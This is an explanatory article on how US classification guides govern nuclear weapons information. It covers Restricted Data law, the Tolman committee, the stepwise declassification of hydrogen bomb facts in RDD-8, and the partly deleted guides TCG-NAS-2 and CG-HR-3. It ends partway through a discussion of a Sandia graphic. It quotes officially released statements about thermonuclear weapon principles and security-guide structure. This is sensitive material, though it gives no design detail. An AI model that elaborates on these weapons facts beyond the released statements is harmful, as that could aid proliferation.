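# Classification guides for nuclear weapons information, and how AI forget sets compare

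## What a classification guide is and who may write one

A classification guide is a US government document that lists which information on a subject is secret, how secret it is, and which information anyone may publish. Reviewers use these guides when they mark a report or clear it for release. The Department of Energy (DOE) writes the guides for nuclear weapons, sometimes jointly with other agencies.

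The explosive yield of a nuclear device, usually given in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), shows why classification guides are needed. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the regulation that governs nuclear secrecy across the US government, officials presume that the yield range of a US nuclear test, such as "less than 20 kilotons", is unclassified, but that the yields of specific weapons in military use are classified. A single rule making all yields open or all yields secret would get one of these cases wrong, so a guide records which yields are classified and which are not.

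### The Atomic Energy Acts and "born classified" data

Nuclear secrecy in the United States is based on a statute, unlike most American secrecy, which is based on presidential orders. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved control of atomic energy from the Army, which had run the Manhattan Project, to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but kept the project's strict controls on information. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter on the history of these controls, describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes that had set up a programme to restrict the spread of information by the time the chapter was written. Congress named the protected information Restricted Data, and the Commission's authority over it later passed to DOE.

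The 1954 Act, as amended, defines Restricted Data (RD) as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category under section 142 of the Act.

The word "all" means that the definition has no exception for data that no official has looked at yet, or for data that a private person worked out without government help. *Restricted Data*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that this is why people call such data "born classified". On that reading, a university physicist's new weapon design would be classified as soon as the physicist wrote it down.

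Under the Department of Energy's regulation, new information that fits the definition is presumed to be RD until the Director of DOE's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination" about it. To keep it secret, the Director must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". If significant doubt about the need for secrecy remains, the Director may not classify it. Until the Director decides, holders must protect a document containing the information as at least Secret. The minimum was Confidential, the lowest level, until DOE raised it in the 2018 revision because most RD turns out to be Secret.

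Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify information that someone generated outside a government contract, and must do so in writing. DOE must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though the notice need not reveal any details. This procedure seems hard to reconcile with the strong reading of "born classified". If the physicist's design were already secret when written, the Secretary would seem to have nothing left to decide. The regulation does not resolve this, because the presumption about new information has no stated exception for private work, yet private work becomes RD by a written decision.

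National Security Information (NSI) covers all classified information outside the nuclear categories, such as intelligence or the vulnerabilities of installations. Unlike RD, it becomes classified only when an authorised official decides that it needs protection. The rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Like the RD rules, the text published by the ISOO (the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives) bars officials from classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need. The two systems therefore resolve doubtful cases the same way, but until someone makes that decision, possible RD is secret whereas possible NSI is unclassified.

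The order remained in force through 2026. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), director Michael Thomas named it as the source of the rules. None of the notices ISOO lists up to early November announces a successor.

### Four categories and three levels

Every piece of classified information has a category and a level. The category depends on the legal authority for classifying the information, and determines who may declassify it. Most of the examples below come from the Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification* (2012), a booklet for staff who have just received a security clearance.

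| Category | What it covers | Legal basis | Who places information in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data (RD) | Weapon design and manufacture, production of special nuclear material, naval reactor design | Atomic Energy Act | Director of DOE's Office of Classification |
| Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) | Mainly the military use of nuclear weapons: yields, stockpile quantities, storage locations | Atomic Energy Act | DOE and the Department of Defense jointly |
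| Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI) | Intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, where the comparable US information is RD | Atomic Energy Act | DOE and the Director of National Intelligence jointly |
| National Security Information (NSI) | All other classified information, such as intelligence or safeguards for nuclear facilities | Executive Order 13526 | Officials with original classification authority |

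The name Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is misleading, because the information is still classified. It has been moved out of the RD category, which requires DOE and the Department of Defense to agree that it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and that safeguards like those for NSI will protect it well enough. Weapon yields, for example, have been moved from RD to FRD. DOE's regulation lists them among the things presumed to be RD, while both the booklet and the Department of Defense's *Classification* (2020), a chapter of its nuclear weapons handbook, give them as examples of FRD.

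TFNI got its name and marking only in 2010. Before then, documents with this information looked much like NSI and had no marking to exempt them from automatic declassification, the procedure by which NSI becomes public after a set date or event. This gap mattered because facts about a foreign weapons programme may be the same as facts about the American one. None of the three categories under the Atomic Energy Act is subject to automatic declassification, so someone has to decide to release the information.

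The level ranks the harm that a disclosure could do. To classify information as Top Secret, officials must reasonably expect its disclosure to cause "exceptionally grave damage to the national security", and for Secret, "serious damage". These tests are nearly the same for the nuclear categories and NSI, except that Top Secret nuclear information must also be "vital to the national security". NSI is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage the national security, while the Confidential test for the nuclear categories is undue risk to the common defense and security. New information must meet that same test to become RD, so anything that qualifies as RD is at least Confidential. At every level, the responsible official must be able to identify or describe the harm.

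These tests are too broad to sort individual facts, because two competent people could interpret "serious damage" differently and place the same number at different levels. The earlier version of the regulation had some examples of RD at each level, but the Department of Energy removed them in 2018 as unnecessary. A reader who wants to know the level of a particular fact has to consult a guide.

### Classifying information and classifying documents

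The verb "classify" refers to two different acts. An official classifies information by deciding that a fact needs protection, and the guide records that decision. A reviewer classifies a document by finding the fact in it and marking the document to match. In the regulation, "information" means facts, data or knowledge apart from the medium that holds them, and "matter" means the medium itself, whether paper, email or a file in transit.

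Declassification is split in the same way. If DOE decides that a fact is no longer secret, an old report that contains it keeps its markings until someone with the right authority has reviewed the report. The DOE booklet warns new staff that even a report whose printed declassification date has passed needs this review. A declassified report may still contain sensitive material that DOE will not release.

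Unauthorised publication does not declassify a nuclear secret, although a senior DOE official will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. Until it is declassified, people with access may not confirm, correct or expand on the published information. The reasoning is that an insider's comment could do more damage than the publication did, since it would show readers which of the many claims in the open literature are accurate. The secret can be thought of as including the government's confirmation, which is why officials protect even a sentence that anyone can read in a magazine.

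Original classification is deciding for the first time whether information should be classified. For RD, the Director makes this decision in steps set out by the regulation. The Director first checks for forbidden motives. Nobody may classify nuclear information to hide a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and information that bears solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety must stay unclassified. The Director then consults the presumptions, which are two lists of subject areas, one generally RD and the other generally unclassified. New information can be an exception to these presumptions.

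After that, the Director weighs seven criteria. One is whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system look foolish. Four concern harm: publication could help someone develop countermeasures against US weapons, help an adversary seeking nuclear weapons, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. The last two favour publication if it would benefit the public, or benefit government programmes through lower costs or better public acceptance. The regulation assigns no weights to the criteria, so much depends on the Director's judgement.

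Original authority over NSI is spread much more widely than in the nuclear system, where the equivalent decisions go through one office. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and the officials they delegate it to all hold this authority. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* cites an Air Force notice of August 2026 that counted hundreds of such officials and attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification to their outdated programs.

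Derivative classification means applying an existing classification decision to a document. For nuclear information, RD Derivative Classifiers do this work. They are trained reviewers who compare documents in their areas of expertise with the guides. DOE added "Derivative" to their title in 2018 to clarify that they make no original classification decisions. If no guidance covers a piece of information, the reviewer has to refer the question to the Director.

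Reviewers also have more freedom to raise a classification than to lower it. They may classify a document or raise its level based on a guide or an older classified document with marked paragraphs. They need a guide or an official bulletin to lower the level, and they may not declassify anything without separate delegated authority. As a result, reviewers probably copy the marking of an over-marked paragraph in an old report into new reports, but cannot use a correctly marked paragraph to lower the level of an over-marked report.

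### What a guide contains

The Department of Energy defines a classification guide as "a written record of detailed instructions, approved by an appropriate authority". The instructions must identify explicitly whether specific information is classified, and they usually concern a single system, plan, project or programme. If information is classified, the guide gives its level and category. It also gives the duration for National Security Information (NSI), but not for the nuclear categories, which have no expiry date. This definition is from the 2018 revision of the department's regulation, in force since January 2019. Copies of the 1997 version still circulate, with different section numbers and some superseded terms.

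A guide is made up of topics, numbered entries that each describe some information and give its classification. The forget sets of AI research, by contrast, often use examples to stand for what a model should lose. Many topics use a "fact of" statement, a statement that something exists or is done, with no further detail. The regulation's own presumptions are partly similar, since they separate general information from more detailed information on the same subject. The regulation presumes that the fact that US weapons use safety features such as fire-resistant components is unclassified, but that functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are RD. Likewise, general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are open, while details of the critical steps are secret.

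### Who may write one

Agencies other than DOE may write classification guides, but only DOE may use one to classify new nuclear information. The Director of the Office of Classification develops DOE's guides and writes joint guides with the Department of Defense, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NASA and other agencies where they share responsibility for a subject. Another agency may write a guide that includes RD or FRD topics, but it must coordinate the guide with the Director before issuing it and check it against DOE's current guides at least every five years. In effect, the agency applies decisions made elsewhere to its own programmes.

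The Federation of American Scientists put the number of guides across the whole government at more than two thousand when Obama signed the 2009 order, and called them the "detailed operating instructions" of the classification system. Few outsiders see the nuclear guides. Agencies must limit even DOE's unclassified guides to people with a need to know, and a released guide may have its topics deleted, as TCG-NAS-2 did.

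DOE encourages people who have access to challenge any classification they think improper, whether of a document or of a guide topic. Their own agency can answer only questions of interpretation. A challenge to an RD topic itself goes to the Director, and the final appeal goes to the Associate Under Secretary for Environment, Health, Safety and Security, a more senior DOE official.

An outside body, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, hears appeals of agencies' NSI decisions. Its declassification rulings bind the whole government, and agencies must write them into their guides. Under procedures that ISOO issued in August 2026, the panel's staff will ask agencies to confirm that they have done so. The panel is slow. More than 1,200 appeals are waiting, and over half of them reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. The panel cannot rule on nuclear topics, because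 DOE removes the RD, FRD and TFNI portions of a document before the panel sees it.

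## The first declassification guides and the stepwise release of hydrogen bomb facts

*Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter of Arvin Quist's history of US classification, counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first major declassification of nuclear information, because the explosion showed that a bomb using enriched uranium was possible. The bombing of Nagasaki three days later showed the same for plutonium. Other countries could now work on a bomb knowing that it was possible, although neither explosion revealed how to build one.

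Within days the War Department published the Smyth Report, a general account of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth could include information only if it passed three tests. It had to help readers understand the project or help scientists in their work. Competent scientists had to know it already or be able to work it out. It also had to have no real bearing on bomb production, or be something that about fifteen people could discover in a college laboratory within a year. Officials expected this limited release to make the remaining secrets easier to keep, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account by the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI).

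### The Tolman committee

The Smyth Report did not satisfy the project's scientists, who wanted more freedom to do research in the open, or its contractors, who wanted the Army to release their wartime reports. In November 1945, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, asked his adviser Richard Tolman of Caltech to draft a declassification policy. Tolman formed a committee of seven scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. In its first report, quoted in Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, the committee doubted that hiding science could protect the country for long. It accepted that secrecy was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought that the same secrecy would weaken the United States "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years.

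The committee started with a list of topics covering the whole project, from uranium separation to medicine, and put each topic in one of three classes:

- Class I was for immediate release. It held basic science with little direct application to weapons or to the production of their materials.
- Class II was information that would benefit science or industry but also had a direct bearing on weapons or production. Its release date would depend on how likely war seemed.
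- Class III was to stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really declined.

John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the review system, gave examples in *Physics Today* in November 1950. Fluorine chemistry was in Class I because of its importance to industry, theories of weapon efficiency were in Class II, and weapon design was in Class III. Stockpile figures were also in Class III, but for a different reason. The committee wanted to leave the disclosure of military policy to the President and Congress.

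The committee sorted the topics using eight criteria in favour of release and three against. It considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the criteria in favour but decided against it. This is a little surprising, since those criteria already included information substantially known outside the project and information that anyone could get from theory or minor experiments.

President Truman approved the policy in March 1946, and the list of topics became the *Declassification Guide for Responsible Reviewers*, dated 30 March. The guide was itself classified. The committee had advised giving each reviewer only the relevant part, because the whole list gave an overall picture of the project. Manley thought this problem was unavoidable, because nobody could accurately define what was to remain secret "without making undesirable revelations in the definition itself". The number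 of parts is uncertain, since OSTI counts four initial guides and Quist counts six.

The guide also left open how to treat information it did not mention. At first the Army blocked publication of anything the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Several of the project's scientists objected that the committee had meant to give broad guidance and leave the details to reviewers. They won, and the reviewers' judgement became part of the procedure. By the end of 1946 the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents.

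### The 1948 guide and its tables

Britain and Canada had contributed to the wartime work, so a release by either of them or by the United States could reveal what the other two were keeping secret. Representatives of the three countries met in Washington on 14–16 November 1947 to discuss revisions to the guide. Their discussions led to the *Declassification Guide for General Application* of 15 March 1948. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions* (2002), known as RDD-8, reproduces Tables A and B of the 1948 guide in an appendix.

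Table A has a row for each of fifteen substances or groups of substances, and columns for basic chemistry, metallurgy, extra-nuclear physics, nuclear physics and technology. "Yes" in a cell means that reviewers could declassify that kind of information, and "No" means that it stayed secret for the time being. For deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, the chemistry and both kinds of physics are "Yes" and the technology is "No". For graphite, nuclear physics is also "No", but a footnote limits the row to high-purity graphite made for use in reactors. The technology column is "No" for every substance. According to a footnote, this column covers actual manufacturing operations, reasonable alternatives to them, and laboratory work from which a reader could clearly infer them.

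Table B does the same for the nuclear properties of individual isotopes, but also limits the quantity of material used. For example, reviewers could release an isotope's exact mass only if measuring it took no more material than the table allowed. The limits ranged from "tracer quantities" to grams, with no limit for the most common isotopes. A measurement that was harmless in itself might still reveal how much of a rare material the project had. Uranium-236 has its own column, where every answer is "No", even for whether its existence could be released. The only exception, given in a footnote, let authors mention it as a decay product of plutonium-240.

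Tables like these are easy to apply, but each cell covers a wide range of information. The Atomic Energy Commission issued a revised guide in November 1950, and the decisions of that year divided some of the cells. Reviewers could now release measurements of how graphite interacts with neutrons, as long as the measurements did not reveal a value below a stated number.

Another decision in 1950 held that the idea of implosion, one of the two ways of setting off a fission bomb, "need not be considered classified", but direct reference to it was still forbidden. The purpose was to free research papers that reviewers had been holding back only because a reader might infer the idea from them. In 1951 the Commission released the "mere fact" that implosion may be used, so authors could then refer to it directly.

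### RDD-8 as a record of decisions

RDD-8 is the eighth edition of a list of declassification decisions that the Department of Energy first published in June 1994. Its compilers searched half a century of staff papers, minutes, press releases and old guides for these decisions and copied the wording as exactly as they could. Each entry is numbered by year and by order within that year, so 79-2 is the second decision of 1979. Exceptions that applied at the time are in italics. The compilers warn that they may have missed some decisions in the files, so some facts may have become public earlier than the list shows.

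A notice in RDD-8 forbids anyone to use the report as the basis for declassifying documents without specific authorisation. In the overview, however, the Department of Energy allows trained declassifiers to use the list "sparingly" and as a last resort, when no other guidance exists, the entry clearly applies, and the subject is either one they may review or one with no potential for sensitive content. The two passages conflict, unless the overview is itself the authorisation that the notice requires.

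According to both passages, reviewers should consult the guides first because the entries lack the context the guides supply. Outsiders usually cannot check that context, since most of the source documents are still classified because of other information they contain. In *Weapons Classification Guide*, Greenewald (2015) describes requesting an April 1960 weapons guide. The request took about eight years, and the released copy was still heavily classified.

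### The hydrogen bomb, fact by fact

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, gets part of its energy from the fusion of light elements. The table lists the entries on hydrogen bombs in RDD-8, in wording close to the official text.

| Entry | What became unclassified | Limit in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 48-2 (1948) | Speculation about the "Super", an early name for the hydrogen bomb | Only by people outside the armed forces and the Commission |
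| 51-1 (1951) | The relation of commonly known reactions of light elements to work on thermonuclear weapons | General statements |
| 54-2 (1954) | The date, or estimated date, when a thermonuclear weapon may be an actuality | None |
| 62-10 (1962) | Certain operational US missiles have thermonuclear warheads | Missiles not named |
| 68-8 (1968) | Thermonuclear devices with yields of 5 kilotons or more exist | Mere existence |
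| 72-11 (1972) | A fission "primary" triggers a reaction in thermonuclear fuel called a "secondary" | None |
| 74-8 (1974) | The thermonuclear fuels of the Mike test (1952) and the Bravo test (1954) | These two tests |
| 79-2 (1979) | Radiation from a fission explosive can be contained and used to compress and ignite a physically separate component containing thermonuclear fuel | Any elaboration is classified |
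| 91-1 (1991) | Some secondaries contain fissile or fissionable materials | Material, location, use and weapon unspecified |
| 93-2 (1993) | Uranium is among those materials | Other materials, location, use and weapon unspecified |
| 98-2 (1998) | Secondary designs containing liquid or gaseous isotopes of hydrogen exist | No elaboration |
| 00-5 (2000) | Some secondaries contain enriched uranium of any assay (degree of enrichment) | Weapons unspecified, no elaboration |

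The 1948 entry let outsiders such as journalists speculate about the Super in print, but not the Commission's own staff, presumably because readers would have taken their guesses as confirmation. Two years later, Manley still found the subject "singularly unilluminated by official statements". Under the 1946 Act, the five Commissioners could release information only if they found that publishing it would not adversely affect the common defense and security. This test was hard to meet because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. Congress relaxed it in 1954, requiring only that publication pose no "undue risk".

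The 1972 and 1979 decisions show most clearly how a release moves the line between public and classified information. The 1972 decision declassified the fact that a hydrogen bomb has a primary that triggers a secondary. RDD-8 lists no release on how the primary acts on the secondary until 1979. The decision that year released a one-sentence explanation, followed by a note that any elaboration would be classified.

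This kind of limit partly avoids the problem Manley described, because it puts everything further off limits without listing any of it. But it helps reviewers less than Table A did. A reviewer can pass the 1979 sentence if a report repeats it word for word. If the author has reworded it or added a drawing or an example, the reviewer has to decide whether the change is an elaboration, and the entry includes no test for that.

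RDD-8 gives no reason for the 1979 decision. That year, the US government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, over an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland. An affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* states that the article contained a significant amount of information properly classified as Secret Restricted Data. The dates alone cannot establish whether the case led to the release.

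The entries on secondaries reveal information in smaller steps. In 1991 the department confirmed that some secondaries contain fissile or fissionable materials, but did not say which materials, where in the secondary, for what use or in which weapons. In 1993, the year it began its openness initiative, it named uranium but gave no further details. The entry for 2000 adds little. The 1974 decision gave more detail about particular devices by naming the fuels of two tests, but both tests were by then at least twenty years old.

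A 1959 decision declassified the size, weight and shape of some thermonuclear weapons, but kept secret anything that revealed the existence of one less than 24 inches in diameter or lighter than 2,000 pounds. In 1960 these limits were lowered to 18 inches and 690 pounds. A 1988 decision declassified the fact that a thermonuclear "assembly system" 8 inches or more in diameter existed or could be designed. The diameter of an assembly system may not be the same measurement as the diameter of a complete weapon, so the 1988 figure may not be comparable with the earlier two.

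Reasons are rare in RDD-8, and the entries on the principles of the hydrogen bomb have none. A few reasons appear elsewhere in the Department of Energy's list:

- **Visibility.** A 1953 decision released the visible size and shape of bombs carried outside aircraft, because nobody could stop people from seeing or photographing them. Officials still did not have to tell onlookers what the object was. A 1957 decision treated thermonuclear weapons in a similar way.
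- **Prior disclosure.** In 1953 the Commission released methods of testing nuclear materials for gold and mercury, since the open literature already covered them fully.
- **Policy.** A 1964 decision cleared one sentence about the combined explosive force of the US and Soviet arsenals so that the President could use it at a disarmament conference.

Civilian research had a larger effect than any of these. According to Quist, the Commission declassified much reactor information in the mid-1950s so that industry could build and run power stations. Research on controlled fusion, which aims to get useful power from fusion reactions, also became public in this period. In 1955 the only public facts were that the government was interested in it and where the work was being done. RDD-8 dates the release of all information on the programme to 1959, but Quist says the United States and Britain announced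 a joint declassification of the research in August 1957. On either date, the whole field became public within about four years, while the government was still releasing facts about the hydrogen bomb one at a time four decades later.

RDD-8 also covers pure fusion weapons. In 1967 the Commission released only the fact that it was doing research on them. In 1998 the department added that it had invested substantially in developing one, that no credible design had resulted, and that the United States neither had nor was developing such a weapon. Other countries had learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. Learning that a large American effort had failed might instead discourage a rival from trying to build a pure fusion weapon, though RDD-8 does not give that as the reason for the 1998 release.

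## TCG-NAS-2, a released guide with its topics deleted

Outsiders can read parts of one weapons guide, the Department of Energy's *Joint DOE/DoD Topical Classification Guide for Nuclear Assembly Systems* (1997), known as TCG-NAS-2. In *Did Sandia use a thermonuclear secondary in a product logo?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2024) describes the copy he received in 2021 after a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets the public ask for government records.

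DOE deleted the title and almost all the text of each of the nine chapters, as well as the list of figures and the index. Most of the introduction survives, along with a table describing a test object, some definitions and most of the abbreviations. The surviving definitions include implosion-assembled weapons and mention gun-assembled ones, so Wellerstein slightly exaggerates when he complains that DOE deleted even words like "implosion" and "gun-type". But the released text doesn't define "nuclear assembly system", the subject of the guide. The most useful part for an outsider is the introduction, which explains how the guide works.

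### Three tiers of guides

The introduction describes TCG-NAS-2 as part of a three-tier system of guides. DOE and the Department of Defense thought it impractical to put all the detailed guidance in one document because weapons programmes had produced so much information. The top tier is CG-W-5, a joint policy guide of October 1995 that outlines nuclear weapons classification. Topical guides such as TCG-NAS-2 form the second tier and expand on the policy for particular aspects of weapons in research, design, production and the stockpile. Local guides, the third tier, cover individual components or systems in much more detail.

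The *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* names at least eight other series of topical guides, with abbreviations such as TCG-SAFF-1 and TCG-WPMU-1. Other DOE rules depend on these guides. For example, an order from the Department of Energy (2010) on two kinds of sensitive weapon data specifies only that the data are RD or FRD and either Secret or Top Secret. Anyone who needs a more specific answer has to look in another topical guide, on the "use control" of nuclear weapons.

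Reviewers should consult a local guide if their site or programme has one. If an agency other than DOE is funding the work and has issued no guide, they must use TCG-NAS-2 for any RD or FRD within its scope. A reviewer who finds that two guides conflict must contact a classification office. The introduction has no rule that a more specific guide overrides a more general one.

### Chapters, topics and ranges

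Each chapter has the same four parts:

- general discussion
- reasons for classification
- broad guidance
- topics

DOE kept these headings when it deleted the text under them. The topics take up fourteen pages in Chapter 2 and one page in Chapter 6.

Each numbered topic on RD or FRD ends with an abbreviation of its level and category, such as "SRD" for Secret Restricted Data. The level often depends on whether the information concerns a specified weapon or weapons in general. A "U" marks information as unclassified but does not clear it for publication, because other controls may apply. One is Official Use Only, a marking for unclassified information that could harm government, commercial or private interests if it reached people who do not need it for their work. If a topic requires this marking, it must also cite the FOIA exemption that might justify withholding the information.

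Some RD topics also have the notation "(N)", for Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information. This is Secret or Top Secret RD that reveals how the components of a nuclear bomb, warhead or test device work or are designed. The marking applies only within the Department of Defense, so DOE staff must add it before sending a document there. For details, TCG-NAS-2 refers readers to an order that DOE replaced in August 2026 with *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026). Under the new order, classification guides still determine which documents need the marking.

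Some topics cover information that can fall at more than one level. The guide shows this with a range, and the punctuation matters:

| Notation | Possible classifications |
|---|---|
| U-TS | Anything from Unclassified to Top Secret, including Confidential and Secret |
| U/TS | Unclassified or Top Secret, and nothing between |

When a topic gives a range of levels, subtopics or notes must explain when each level applies, so reviewers don't choose for themselves. One note survives in Chapter 5 without its topic: "Classify the same as the information revealed." An instruction like this contains no level, so the reviewer has to find it in another topic.

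The introduction also has short rules on association and compilation, in which pieces of unclassified information become classified when someone puts them together.

### Eight changes in twenty years

TCG-NAS-2 replaced a September 1985 guide. A page at the front of TCG-NAS-2 records eight changes to it. The first three came in June, August and November 1999, and the next three in February 2001, August 2002 and April 2003. Change 7 came twelve years later, in August 2015, and Change 8 in February 2019.

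The five-year review rule for guides with RD or FRD topics was already in the *Code of Federal Regulations* before the 2018 revision. The twelve-year gap shows that reviewers used the same pages for a long time. It does not prove that anyone missed a review, since a review may have found nothing to change.

DOE makes these changes by replacing pages, and the header of each replaced page gives the change number. Pages from Change 8 appear in all nine chapters and most of the introduction, so the released guide is largely a 2019 text, although its cover is from 1997. For example, the introduction covers TFNI, a category named in 2010. The introduction also contains a sentence of standard wording that was never completed, with a bracketed instruction to enter "the appropriate agency or organization" where it should name the body responsible for Official Use Only decisions.

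Staff may copy the guide locally unless told otherwise, but anyone who holds a copy must be on a distribution list to receive the changes. Someone who has a copy but isn't on the list could keep applying a topic that DOE had since revised.

### Why guides are themselves protected

TCG-NAS-2 was a Secret document containing Restricted Data. The problem Manley saw in the first guide, that defining a secret may reveal it, applies even to single words. According to TCG-NAS-2's appendix of abbreviations, some of the terms and acronyms are classified, and an acronym has the same classification as the term it stands for, even when it appears alone.

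The law also allows unclassified guides to be restricted. The introduction to TCG-NAS-2 lists classification guidance, and excerpts from it, as examples of information that may be Official Use Only because of its value to law enforcement. This could apply even to a topic that describes something unclassified.

The Department of Energy (2006) explained its reasons for such secrecy in a letter to Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who had asked for the *Historical Records Declassification Guide* of October 2005 (CG-HR-3). DOE sent him the guide with "unclassified but sensitive" information deleted. DOE argued that the deleted parts would show terrorists how information is protected, and so help them get around the protections.

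This argument has some merit, because an adversary with a complete guide would know which subjects officials considered most sensitive and which details to look for. But the deletions also hide the limits from people who need to know them to write about nuclear weapons without revealing secrets. Wellerstein found the deletions in TCG-NAS-2 absurd partly because the guide apparently contained examples of what people could say in public.

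The legal grounds for withholding guides have changed. In 2006 DOE relied on FOIA exemption 2, which covers internal rules and practices. According to a note in TCG-NAS-2, the part of that exemption about circumvention stopped applying in March 2011. DOE marked its deletions in TCG-NAS-2 with exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects.

### CG-HR-3, a more legible guide

CG-HR-3 shows what the parts of a guide look like when DOE leaves them readable. It covers National Security Information in historical records more than 25 years old. Under the executive order then in force, such records would become public automatically from the end of 2006 unless the information in them fell under one of nine exemptions. The guide lists fifteen subject areas, including naval reactors, intelligence and the transport of nuclear weapons, in which DOE wanted to keep some information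 secret for longer.

The guide's chapter on safeguards and security covers the physical protection of nuclear materials and sites. It starts with general information that defines the terms and gives the reason for secrecy, which is to deny adversaries information that would help them plan an attack, get past security equipment or defeat the guards. Broad guidance follows, describing in prose which kinds of information have lost their sensitivity with age. The topics come last, and the table gives four pairs of them in slightly shortened wording.

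| Subject | Not marked "Retain Classification" | Marked "Retain Classification" | When the retained information becomes declassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to put to people who make nuclear threats | A list of questions without elaboration | A list of questions with elaboration | It no longer benefits a malefactor |
| Nuclear threat messages | General contents, or case histories without exploitable details | Exploitable details, such as detailed scenarios | It no longer benefits a malefactor |
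| Security of a site | An obsolete plan or system, if the information does not apply to another site | An operational security system | DOE no longer uses the system |
| Vulnerabilities of DOE sites | In documents from before 1980 | In documents from 1980 or later | The vulnerability no longer exists |

The first two pairs separate general information from detail, much as the 1979 decision on the hydrogen bomb did. The other two pairs depend on age or current use, so two equally detailed descriptions of a security system can be classified differently.

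Each retained topic has a code for the exemption and the duration. "25X2; EV" means that the information would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction and stays classified until an event described in a note. Other codes specify a date or a number of years. Information that identifies a confidential human source has no date because it never becomes public automatically.

When reviewers decide to keep a record secret under CG-HR-3, they write the topic number on its cover. DOE tries to keep the same numbers across editions so that later reviewers can find the records affected by a changed topic. CG-HR-4 had succeeded CG-HR-3 by the time of a review by the Department of Energy (2022).

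The guide has a more permissive default rule than TCG-NAS-2, at least in its safeguards chapter. Historical NSI on safeguards is unclassified if no topic covers it, although reviewers must refer any doubtful case to DOE. Under TCG-NAS-2, a reviewer who finds no guidance must ask what the classification is.

DOE also deleted parts of CG-HR-3, including the topics on communications security and on finding hidden listening devices, but left the headings and general explanation of both subjects. Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Releases Historical Records Declassification Guide*, pointed to the guide's appendix summarising the history of nuclear weapons accidents. Anything beyond that summary has to go through classification review.

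CG-HR-3 was unclassified and excludes RD and FRD, while TCG-NAS-2 is mostly about those categories. The contrast between the two releases is therefore not good evidence that DOE became more secretive between 2006 and 2021. A fairer comparison would need two releases of the same weapons guide.

### An approved drawing and a test object

Pictures are harder to judge by written topics, because a fact-of statement can leave out size and shape, but any drawing has to show some shape and proportions. A reader may be unable to tell which features the artist meant to be accurate. Sinkula (2018), in *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, counts drawings, photographs and visual displays as documents, so the ordinary rules apply to them. The classifications in TCG-NAS-2 also apply to models and replicas of weapons.

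DOE approved a drawing of a staged weapon, a thermonuclear weapon with more than one stage. The *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020), an introduction to the US nuclear deterrent for officials and the public, reprints it with a caption that labels it unclassified and cites TCG-NAS-2 as the source. Wellerstein describes it as two circles in a box, perhaps inside a reentry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. The drawing doesn't show real sizes, positions or materials.

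According to Wellerstein, DOE guidance has permitted no other depiction of such a weapon since the 1990s. Outsiders cannot check this against the guide because DOE deleted the guide's list of figures. The handbook is not conclusive evidence either, since its editors describe it as "neither authoritative nor directive".

Even this drawing caused trouble in 1999, when a congressional committee under Christopher Cox published a report on Chinese nuclear espionage. Wellerstein recounts that the report sensationalized the fact that visitors to Los Alamos could get a booklet containing the drawing, although the drawing was unclassified. He thinks episodes like this give DOE a second reason, besides preventing the spread of weapons, to avoid pictures that look secret.

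TCG-NAS-2 also specifies an imaginary object that people can discuss freely. An unclassified table describes a "multipurpose test object" with four layers: polyethylene in the centre, then tungsten, more polyethylene, and a thin shell of stainless steel. The object has a radius of about 8 centimetres, and the table gives the density and dimensions of each layer. Wellerstein says programmers can use such an object to check whether simulation software would probably work on real weapons. They can then publish the test without revealing a weapon's materials or design.

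Britain's weapons establishment at Aldermaston made something similar in the 1990s, the MACE (Modal Analysis Correlation Exercise) assembly, to test structural models. Wellerstein considers MACE safer to use in publications because it looks obviously artificial.

### The Sandia graphic

Sandia National Laboratories, one of DOE's weapons laboratories, used a less obviously artificial picture to advertise SIERRA, its engineering simulation software. Wellerstein noticed the picture on Reddit, in slides from 2007 that Sandia staff had shown at a meeting in Luxembourg. To him it looked like a cutaway of a thermonuclear weapon, which he would not have expected DOE to release. He then found it in at least half a dozen other presentations in OSTI's public database, most from about 2007 to 2011.

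He considered several explanations:

- **A mistake.** Reviewers do make mistakes, but he found it almost impossible that they would repeat such a conspicuous one for years.
- **A deliberate leak.** Staff would risk their jobs and their freedom, and a spy would pass secrets quietly to a foreign government instead of putting them in a logo.
- **Disinformation.** He could not see whom Sandia would be trying to fool. Officials have also historically disliked false information, because it may draw attention to the truth or help readers narrow down the possibilities.
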